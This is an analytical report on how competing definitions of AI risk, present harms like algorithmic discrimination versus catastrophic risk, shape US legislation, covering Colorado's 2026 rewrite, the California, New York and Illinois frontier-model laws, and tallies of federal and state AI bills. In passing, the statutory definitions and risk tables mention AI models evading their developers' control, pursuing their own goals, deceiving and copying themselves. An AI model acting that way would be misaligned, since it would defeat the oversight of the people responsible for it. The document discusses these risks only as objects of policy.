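# How Competing Definitions of AI Risk Decide Which Harms Legislation Addresses

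## Two definitions of AI risk and the path from problem to law

A law on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from an idea of what those risks are, and in 2026 two American states started from very different ideas. In May, Colorado repealed companies' duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems. In July, Illinois enacted a law on catastrophes that the most powerful AI models might cause.

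The Colorado duty came from a 2024 act that had made Colorado the first state with comprehensive AI rules, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Legislators replaced the act before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says companies must still tell people when software helps to decide on their job, loan or housing, and people can ask for a human to review a bad result. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing "catastrophic risks" and to hire independent auditors, a first for a state AI law according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A pre-signature text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion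 in property damage, from a single incident. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a woman a mortgage, she is the sort of person Colorado's legislators had in mind, but the Illinois law does not help her.

Colorado's 2024 act reflects the present-harm framing, which defines AI risk as injuries that deployed systems already cause to identifiable people or groups. Biased decisions are the classic example, and newer ones include sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The Illinois law reflects the catastrophic-risk framing, which defines AI risk as rare or future events of very large scale, up to human extinction. Two states are not enough to show a trend, and Colorado still regulates automated decisions, though more lightly than before. But the two cases raise the question of why some harms get into law and stay there while others do not.

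### Where the two definitions came from

The present-harm framing took shape in the 2010s, when researchers and journalists began to test automated systems and publish the error rates. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scored criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, on how likely they were to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were correct, and researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot be fair in both senses when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Anyone who drafts a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" faces the same problem. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test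 of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

Findings like these involved a victim, a product and a company that sold it. The field that grew up around them is known as "AI ethics" or by the initials of fairness, accountability and transparency. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces it to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. People in the field tend to see a biased program as a symptom of older inequalities and to hold its developers responsible.

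Worry about advanced AI is older. Bristow and colleagues trace it to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, the study of how to keep a system doing what its operator wants. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014. Its core is the control problem: human goals are hard to write down completely, and a very capable system pursuing a slightly wrong version of them could do enormous damage before anyone could stop it.

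That concern reached front pages in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures. Other researchers, who studied AI's social effects, sharply criticized the letter, objecting that it dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over harms the industry was already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

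The sentence was short enough that people who disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen, or about what to do, could all sign it. But it contained no cause, responsible party or remedy, and a legislator needs all three to turn a priority into a bill. The pause letter did contain a remedy, which led to much of the quarrel.

### Who holds which view

In Colorado, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite of the state's 2024 AI act stripped out "important safety and testing requirements". Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind both the 2024 act and its replacement, had long campaigned against discrimination by AI. In Illinois, the sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in the words of the Illinois Senate Democrats'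 *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks increasing transparency*. Democratic governors signed both laws, so the difference is not one of party.

Researchers disagree most deeply about probability. The alignment camp (researchers who study the control problem) expects that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents nobody can control. The ethics camp, Bristow and colleagues write, considers the chance of that in the foreseeable future negligible or nil. If it is negligible, money and attention spent on it are diverted from people whom software is harming today. Alignment advocates, who take the risk seriously, have compared working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The camps also differ in values. The alignment camp leans toward counting everyone's welfare equally, including that of future generations, while the ethics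 camp leans toward putting the worst-off first.

Still, the two-camp picture is partly a caricature, and Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge it. Both groups distrust what the companies say about their own responsibility, blame competitive pressure, and support many of the same policy proposals. The labels are also misleading, because bias in policing is a safety matter for the person under arrest, and bias is hardly a "near-term" issue if it lasts for decades. Many people worry about both kinds of harm, and others care most about something else, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or access to open-source models. Open letters are a poor guide to how many people hold both views, because each signature records only one of the signer's concerns.

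The overlap matters a good deal for legislation. Although a person can easily hold two views at once, whoever drafts a bill must set its scope and decide who has which obligations to whom.

### From condition to enforced law

In political science, a *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features and leaves out others. An *issue definition* is a fuller account of what the problem is, who causes it and who should fix it, and it serves as the basis for a policy. A senator can frame AI as a threat to civilisation in a speech, but the senator's staff need an issue definition to write a statute.

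A statute starts with a condition, a state of affairs that people put up with. John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on agendas is still the starting point for most of this research, held that a condition becomes a problem only when people come to believe that someone should do something about it. According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, officials learn of conditions through routine statistics, crises and feedback from existing programmes. Severity alone does not make a condition a problem. Studies of environmental policy found that the measured amount of pollution did not explain how hard governments worked on it, and that a plausible definition of the problem explained more. Turning a misfortune into a problem also takes what Deborah Stone calls a *causal story*, an account that names a cause and a responsible party. *Gender Shades* provided a causal story that was almost ready to use.

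The next stage is the *agenda*, the short list of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. It is short because officials have little time. Kingdon explains what gets onto it using three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people have recognised, proposals that experts have worked out, and the political mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this explanation at length.

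A problem that reaches the agenda may still not lead to a law. Signé reports that later researchers split the process into two windows. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the separate decision window, advocates need votes, and vetoes and party numbers matter. Once enacted, a law can still fail at enforcement for reasons unrelated to how it passed. Colorado's 2024 act had got through every stage except enforcement.

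Rochefort and Cobb (1993) argued in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice* that people continue to dispute what the problem is while a programme is being designed and voted on. That seems right for AI. Two legislators may agree that chatbots endanger children but disagree over whether the fault lies with the model, the app or the parents, and each answer leads to a different bill.

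In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) provides some direct evidence on whether the public's way of defining AI carries over to officials. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress, and sorted them by frame: innovation (growth and jobs), ethics (bias, rights, transparency, safety) and competition (mostly with China). A rise in public use of a frame generally predicted a later rise in attention from Congress, but when he analyzed the frames separately, the effect appeared only for innovation, not for ethics or competition.

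By Schiff's counts, though, the ethics frame appeared in 28 percent of messages from members of Congress, the same share as the innovation frame, but in only 5 percent of the public's. Members presumably picked it up somewhere other than Twitter, perhaps from experts or advocacy groups. The study measures messages, which commit a politician to nothing, and correlation over time, which Schiff is careful not to call causation. It also stops three years before ChatGPT and, as he notes, before the "AI safety" frame became popular, so its results apply to present harms and hardly at all to catastrophe.

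### The power to choose the fight

The idea that definitions carry power goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, who said in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Two sides in politics rarely agree on what they are arguing about, because whoever decides that is much closer to winning.

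Three years later, Schattschneider (1960) explained the mechanism in *The Displacement of Conflicts*. He pictures a line dividing a fixed population. The line's position determines who is on which side, how big the sides are, what the fight is about and who wins. Rotating the line changes all of that, even though nobody has moved. AI fits this picture rather well. If the issue is discrimination, civil-rights groups face employers, lenders, insurers and the firms that sell them software. If the issue is catastrophe, safety researchers face a handful of very large developers, and lenders such as regional banks have no reason to lobby.

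The Colorado rewrite shows how early the alternatives can be set. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor set up a working group in October 2025 and that the legislature adopted the group's mid-March 2026 proposal almost word for word. The official record shows that the bill was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May, so anyone who wanted to argue about the law's purpose had to do it earlier, in the working group.

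Some issues never get that far. Schattschneider observed that people can stop a conflict by providing no arena for it, or no agency with the power to act. He wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias," meaning that any set of institutions makes some conflicts easy to have and others nearly impossible. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called the deliberate form of this "nondecision-making," in which people confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values and procedures. They complained that researchers who studied only actual decisions were missing half of how power is exercised.

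It is hard to study something that did not happen. An issue may be absent because someone suppressed it or because few people cared, and the two look alike from outside. Bachrach and Baratz showed how counting successes can mislead with the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, and so has a perfect record but no power over Congress. Tallies of AI laws have the same weakness because they leave out bills that nobody drafted. Bristow and colleagues list the treatment of workers and the environmental impact of AI among the ethics camp's concerns. Neither the Colorado law nor the Illinois one deals with them, and we can't tell from their text whether anyone kept them out.

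### The question and its rivals

The definition of AI risk decides which harms legislators regulate in at least a weak sense, since a law about catastrophes covers catastrophes. A stronger and more interesting claim is that a different definition would have produced a different law even with the same companies, courts and budgets. Three other explanations could account for much of the record without that stronger claim.

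**Business interests.** Companies may block the rules that hurt them. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, the Daily Herald reported. The two state laws fit this explanation well. The heaviest Illinois duties fall on the few developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Colorado's 2024 act would have reached employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, so it had many more potential opponents. The explanation fits the Illinois audits less well, unless the big developers could handle them easily or preferred them to a worse alternative.

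**Legal powers.** A constitution or a higher government may keep a legislature from regulating a harm it wants to address. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Colorado act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join with an equal-protection challenge. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to hold off enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the rewrite of the act dropped a diversity provision the Justice Department had attacked. The lawsuit may have hurried the vote, but it can't have done much to shape the wording, because the working group had published its text in March, before xAI sued, and the governor had been asking for changes for two years. Fear of such a suit might have shaped the wording, though.

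Compliance costs may explain which rules legislators drop, but only if what matters is the total cost across the economy or the cost to firms that cannot easily pay. The Colorado rewrite removed yearly impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon present as a simplification. Rodriguez called his first law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But Illinois added yearly independent audits, which are also expensive, so expense alone does not explain which rules are dropped. Counting costs across the economy or for firms that cannot easily pay makes this explanation hard to distinguish from business interests.

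These rival explanations are also hard to separate from the definitional one they are meant to replace. Large technology companies lobby on finished bills, but they also influence which problems legislators consider. Khanal and colleagues, whose 2025 work Signé summarises, call them "super policy entrepreneurs", partly because they steer attention toward some AI problems and away from others. A company that persuades legislators to treat biased hiring software as a matter for existing discrimination law has protected its interests by winning an argument about definition. Schattschneider anticipated this overlap when he said that politics takes account of interests without being the same thing as them.

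So a case in which industry got what it wanted is weak evidence for or against the influence of definitions. Better evidence would come from cases where the definition changed while the companies, legal powers and compliance costs stayed roughly the same, or where legislators considered bills that described the same harm in two ways and passed only one.

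## Which harms AI laws cover, by the numbers

Comparing cases requires a rough count of which harms American officials write about and which they regulate. The fullest federal count is in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The documents in the study contain a great deal about insecure and unreliable systems, somewhat more about weapons than about discrimination, and very little about jobs, inequality or the concentration of power.

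### What federal documents address

Hung and colleagues used 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each document's last major step, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include statutes, bills that never passed, executive orders and agency guidance. Each has a score for each of 24 types of risk. A 1 means the risk is absent, a 2 means a brief mention with no specific remedy, and a 3 means detailed measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more.

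Each risk's scores give its *breadth*, the share of all 684 documents that mention it, and its *depth*, the share of those documents that cover it in detail. For example, 87 documents mention unfair discrimination (13 percent breadth), and 37 of those cover it in detail (43 percent depth). The table gives the counts for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Detailed treatments | Depth |
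|---|---|---|---|
| Security holes in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Unreliable or inadequate performance | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive races that reward haste | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
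| Weapons, cyberattack and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 27% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 5% |
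| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Any large customer worries about the two most common risks, security holes and unreliable performance, before buying software. Similarly, of the 14 economic sectors in the study, only national security and public administration have a depth above 60 percent. Much of this material seems to be rules the government wrote for its own use of AI.

The documents don't clearly favor either definition of AI risk. They cover weapons and discrimination in almost equal depth, and the taxonomy splits bias between two categories, with 84 documents mentioning systems that work worse for some groups (the *Gender Shades* problem). Coverage of catastrophic risks is very uneven. Documents deal in detail with people using AI to cause mass harm nearly five times as often as with AI pursuing its own goals, although the argument about catastrophic risk originally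 centered on the control problem. Some loss-of-control material may be counted under "dangerous capabilities", which includes deception and self-copying by AI systems as well as human misuse.

AI laws give the least coverage to harms that fit neither framing in its classic form, such as worse jobs or the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. Hung and colleagues observe that the laws tend to miss harms that are indirect or cumulative, or that nobody is clearly responsible for. Stone's idea of a causal story would predict this pattern. Hung and colleagues also note that risks tend to get more coverage when they match an existing regulatory category. This suggests a different explanation, that drafters cover subjects such as privacy because they have older rules to copy, and the counts can't distinguish between the two.

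Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored the documents. CSET reports that the project chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, warns that the model tends to score a document as covering a harm when the text merely contains governance language. The Initiative had not finished a systematic validation when it published its map of a March 2026 snapshot. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but this kind of error is unlikely to explain the gap between 332 documents and 21.

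The table omits "governance failure", meaning rules that cannot keep up with AI, which would have ranked second by mentions (267) and first by detailed treatments (107). The Initiative states in its *AI Governance Map* that the model handles this category too poorly for the result to be usable. The fraud and weapons rows may be swapped, because the study's appendix prints the definition of each under the other's name. If so, weapons has 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments, and its lead over discrimination is larger than the table shows.

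### What experts consider severe

A risk might get little attention because it is minor. To check this, the MIT study uses *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about the same 24 risks in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

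Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave five risks the highest average severity ratings: dangerous capabilities, competitive races, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The five averages range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order among them is meaningless. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18 percent for power centralisation. The federal documents contain at least 48 detailed treatments of weapons and cyberattacks but only one of power centralisation.

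When the experts were asked to assume practical, cost-effective safeguards, their average severity ratings fell for every risk. They still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The whole federal corpus contains only ten detailed treatments of the last three combined. The experts' severity judgements do not explain why those three are so rarely covered.

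Only 41 of the 251 mentions of competitive races are detailed, so the match may be weaker than the total suggests. US policymakers often describe AI as a contest with China, and the model, which tends to over-attribute, may have counted some documents that present the race as a reason to move faster rather than as a risk.

The survey is not a good measure of what legislators ought to do. Many participants were self-selected, and each rated only risks in their own field, where they may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than practised forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, although the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Survey participants also weren't asked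 whether a law could reduce any of these risks.

The survey's way of measuring harm favours large totals. On its scale for unequal treatment, "catastrophic" means systemic oppression worldwide, so a few thousand wrongly refused mortgages would score low. Someone who wants to put the worst-off first could accept every number in the survey and still reject the ranking.

### Attention by sector

Experts also rated how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors is to each risk, and Hung and colleagues compared those ratings with how the documents cover each sector. They rescaled vulnerability to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. If experts give a sector the maximum rating and a fifth of the documents on that risk mention it, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For each sector, they squared the 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives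 large gaps extra weight. A second version replaces the document share with a geometric mean of share and depth, so many shallow mentions count for little.

Finance and insurance has the largest gap on the first version, and finance and health care have the largest on the second. Experts gave finance the top vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. But the scores are useful only for ranking sectors. The method makes nearly every gap positive, because experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and no sector could appear in every document.

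AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Federal law already forbids banks from refusing a loan because of the applicant's race, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, so some of the gap for them comes from what the archive collects. The same is true of discrimination generally, and probably of environmental harm.

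### What Congress enacted

The 684 documents include both laws and proposals, so they show what officials discuss better than what they enact. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers only enacted texts, 147 of which Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025. Many are single sections of much larger acts, and most come from the annual defence authorisation acts.

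Most of these provisions commission studies, fund research and training, assess systems, convene meetings or order further guidance. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. The Observatory distinguishes risks, which are features of a system such as weak security, from harms, which are the real-world results. It counts about twice as many provisions on risks as on harms, and security is the most common risk. Provisions that offer support or set up institutions outnumber those that mention any risk or harm.

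The defence acts, rather than definitions of risk, may explain part of this. Congress passes one every year, so an AI provision with a military purpose has a regular bill to go into, whereas a provision on biased hiring has to wait for its own. But a legislator who can describe a problem as one of national security can use the defence act too, which makes the effects of definition and procedure hard to separate.

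State officials also stress AI's promise before anyone drafts a bill. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched all 50 states for official committees set up to study AI and found 31, of which 18 had published reports. Across economic sectors, the reports emphasise benefits more than risks. Their discussion of risks is mostly brief and vague and treats each risk in isolation, whereas researchers in the field stress how a system's faults interact with the social setting in which people use it.

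The strongest competitor to both definitions of AI risk may be a definition of AI as an opportunity. That would fit Schiff's finding that only the innovation frame carried over from the public to Congress. But an optimistic report doesn't necessarily prevent regulation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI.

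### What the states enacted

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, a review by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients. They introduced nearly as many bills in that year as the Observatory counts for Congress in five, although the two counts use different definitions. In 2024 the states enacted 99 of 634 bills. The number of bills almost doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the share enacted fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent.

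Of the 144 laws, 67 restrict deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of people. Only 28 put mandates on private companies. An earlier breakdown, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), covers the 136 laws enacted by late November. Of these, 110 place no duty on private firms that develop AI systems or deploy them in their business. Most of the 110 punish or forbid particular uses of AI, or let victims sue. Of the others, 19 bind only public bodies and 26 contain no mandates.

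The other 26 laws put duties on private firms, but most are narrow. Fifteen apply to deployers of AI in a particular trade or for a particular use, including five in health care and one in food delivery. Six apply mainly to chatbots that act as companions or stand in for health professionals. The remaining five laws are broad. They include California's act on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and a Utah act that only postpones the expiry of an existing law on telling customers that they are dealing with AI.

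The surveyed experts put most responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, and at most a moderate amount on users. State legislators have instead mostly targeted people who misuse AI. One reason may be that they see a deepfake as something one person does to another. Another is that a new offence is easy to add to a criminal code and imposes no compliance costs on employers or banks.

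None of the 2025 bills on algorithmic discrimination became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Chance could explain this result. MultiState counted about a dozen bills that would have placed broad duties on deployers, and if each had the same 12 percent chance of enactment as any other AI bill, all twelve would fail roughly one time in five. Colorado's retreat in 2026 makes chance a less likely explanation. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) shows that health-care bills did no better than average, with 9 of 83 enacted.

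By March 2026 legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, more than in all of 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). But in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July, down from 121 laws in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. The final total for 2026 will be higher, because California and nine other states with no new AI law yet were still in session. Brennen's total for 2025 is 159 laws, not 144, so his figures are comparable only with each other.

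The mix of subjects changed more than the total. Companion chatbots became the most active area, with 14 laws from more than 100 bills, up from two laws in 2025. Eight of the 14 came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. At least six laws restrict how health insurers use AI. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the same shift from comprehensive bills to separate bills on specific harms.

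Brennen describes 2026 as a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Some narrower duties survive, and *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, lists anti-discrimination obligations among the year's new requirements. By July, Illinois was the only state close to a full new frontier-model law, while Connecticut had adopted only the whistleblower protection.

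Brennen separately counts 28 laws on data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware. Many give states more control over these sites, for instance by protecting households from higher electricity bills or limiting where operators can buy water. The federal documents hardly mention environmental harm from AI, but state laws cover part of it through rules on utility prices and local water supplies, which a count of "AI laws" alone would leave out.

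An executive order of December 2025 may have influenced this mix. It threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding over their AI laws, but named child safety and data centres among the subjects on which states could keep their laws. Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators toward those two subjects, but that both would probably have drawn a lot of attention anyway.

### Number and force

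These tallies give every law the same weight. California's frontier act counts once, as does its law requiring food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. MultiState's definition of an AI law covers laws on task forces, school budgets and driverless cars. In the federal corpus, a section of a flood-forecasting act that names AI as a possible subject for research fellowships counts as much as a major executive order. Any count of laws enacted in 2024 would include Colorado's act, which never took effect.

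A document can also cover a harm in detail without imposing a legal duty. In the MIT study, a bill that died in committee can score 3, and a document can describe procedures at length without giving anyone the power to punish a company that ignores them. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried to measure enforcement directly. He scored 21 governance instruments, including company commitments, against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3, where a 3 requires both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64. Only 2 percent of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. One person scored a small sample, and a 3 does not mean that a law works. But the results suggest how misleading the American numbers could be in a comparison with Europe, where a single act can cover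 many harms and attach penalties to them.

A law's force depends on whom it binds, what it requires and the penalty for refusing. Frontier laws are a tiny part of state activity by number, but they bind the few companies whose models much of the industry uses. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up policy group Engine, reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. OpenAI called the result a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

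## How statutory wording admits or excludes a harm

A few words in an AI law's definitions clause often determine whether the law covers a particular injury. Those words usually imply a causal story about who or what is to blame. Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) sorts these stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

In a story of accident, nobody guided the action or intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, gives fires, hurricanes and floods as examples. In a story of intent, someone knowingly caused the harm, as when a company chose higher profits over pollution control. In a story of inadvertence, a deliberate action had unwanted side effects, often through ignorance or neglect. A mechanical cause is a machine or person that carries out someone else's will without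 exercising judgement.

All four stories could explain why a hiring program turns away applicants from one ethnic group. The program may have relied on a quirk in the data that no engineer could have spotted (accident). The employer may have trained it on ten years of past hiring decisions and never checked the output (inadvertence). The vendor may have built it to reproduce the preferences of each client's managers (mechanical cause), or a manager may have set the filter on purpose (intent). The rejected applicants suffer the same harm in each case, but a legislator who believes it was an accident has nobody to regulate. The other three explanations support, respectively, a testing duty for employers, a design rule for vendors and a penalty for the manager.

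But a causal story does not determine the policy. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, found that after the vaccine was introduced, American reporters first treated measles as an accident of nature, then blamed ignorance and budget cuts, and finally people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone associated stories of intent with conservatives, yet vaccination policy became more liberal over the same decades, and government took a larger role.

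### From story to remedy

To write an enforceable rule, a legislator has to identify a victim, a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. A 2024 North Carolina law on AI-generated sexual images identifies all four. The victim is the person in the image, and whoever made or shared it caused the harm and is responsible. Making, distributing or possessing such images of identifiable minors is a felony. Under a related statute on private images, the person depicted can sue for damages and for a court order to destroy the image.

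*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) looks for this connection between stories and remedies in 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states. For harms named in North Carolina's documents, it records whether the text goes beyond naming the harm and requires anyone to measure it, take complaints about it or enforce a rule against it. The sexual-image law goes furthest. A pending bill would require developers to report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. For AI used in decisions about welfare benefits, the state has only an advisory plan, which promises that a person will make the final decision but gives claimants no new way to complain. For job losses and unequal access to AI, the plan offers programmes but no individual rights.

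The remedies become vaguer as responsibility moves from individual offenders and developers to public agencies. Stone's argument that stories of intent are the easiest to turn into policy would lead us to expect something similar. North Carolina's plan describes the victims and losses of fraud, but its passage on benefits warns that AI could compromise the "integrity" of decisions and mentions no victim or wrongdoer.

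But Gaikwad and colleagues call this only a descriptive pattern. The agency that decides on benefits is identifiable, and the incident-reporting bill regulates developers without alleging intent. Procedure could also explain the pattern, since the criminal penalties came from the legislature, while the plan came from an executive council that can only advise and cannot create a right to sue. Because 31 of the 49 documents are from North Carolina, the study cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of the powers held by the body that wrote each document.

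### The definition three states share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, contains the most influential American definition of an AI catastrophe. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

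- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act then excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

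Each of these clauses assumes a particular cause of harm. The weapons clause assumes that a human causes the harm with the model's help. The clause on autonomous crime treats the model's act as if a human had done it, which applies the criminal law's idea of intent to a machine that may have none. Stone had classed out-of-control machines as accidents, along with earthquakes. California's legislators moved them out of that category by tying the loss of control to the developer's own decisions about building, storing, using and releasing the model.

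New York and Illinois adopted the same definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original article with one close to California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model.

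The threshold of 50 has no obvious scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53 used more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the findings that open the final act don't explain the change. RAISE originally applied to "critical harm", defined in the *Guide to the RAISE Act* as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The lower figure brings more events into the definition. Other revisions narrowed coverage. A later California State Assembly analysis lists new exemptions and a change that limits some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

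### Whom the state laws bind

In all three states, coverage depends first on computing power. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that RAISE originally also required training costs above $100 million. The amendments removed that test.

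Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a basic report with each new model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report dangers.

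A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their own models internally. Only these large companies can be fined under these provisions, so a smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty under them for ignoring its reporting duties.

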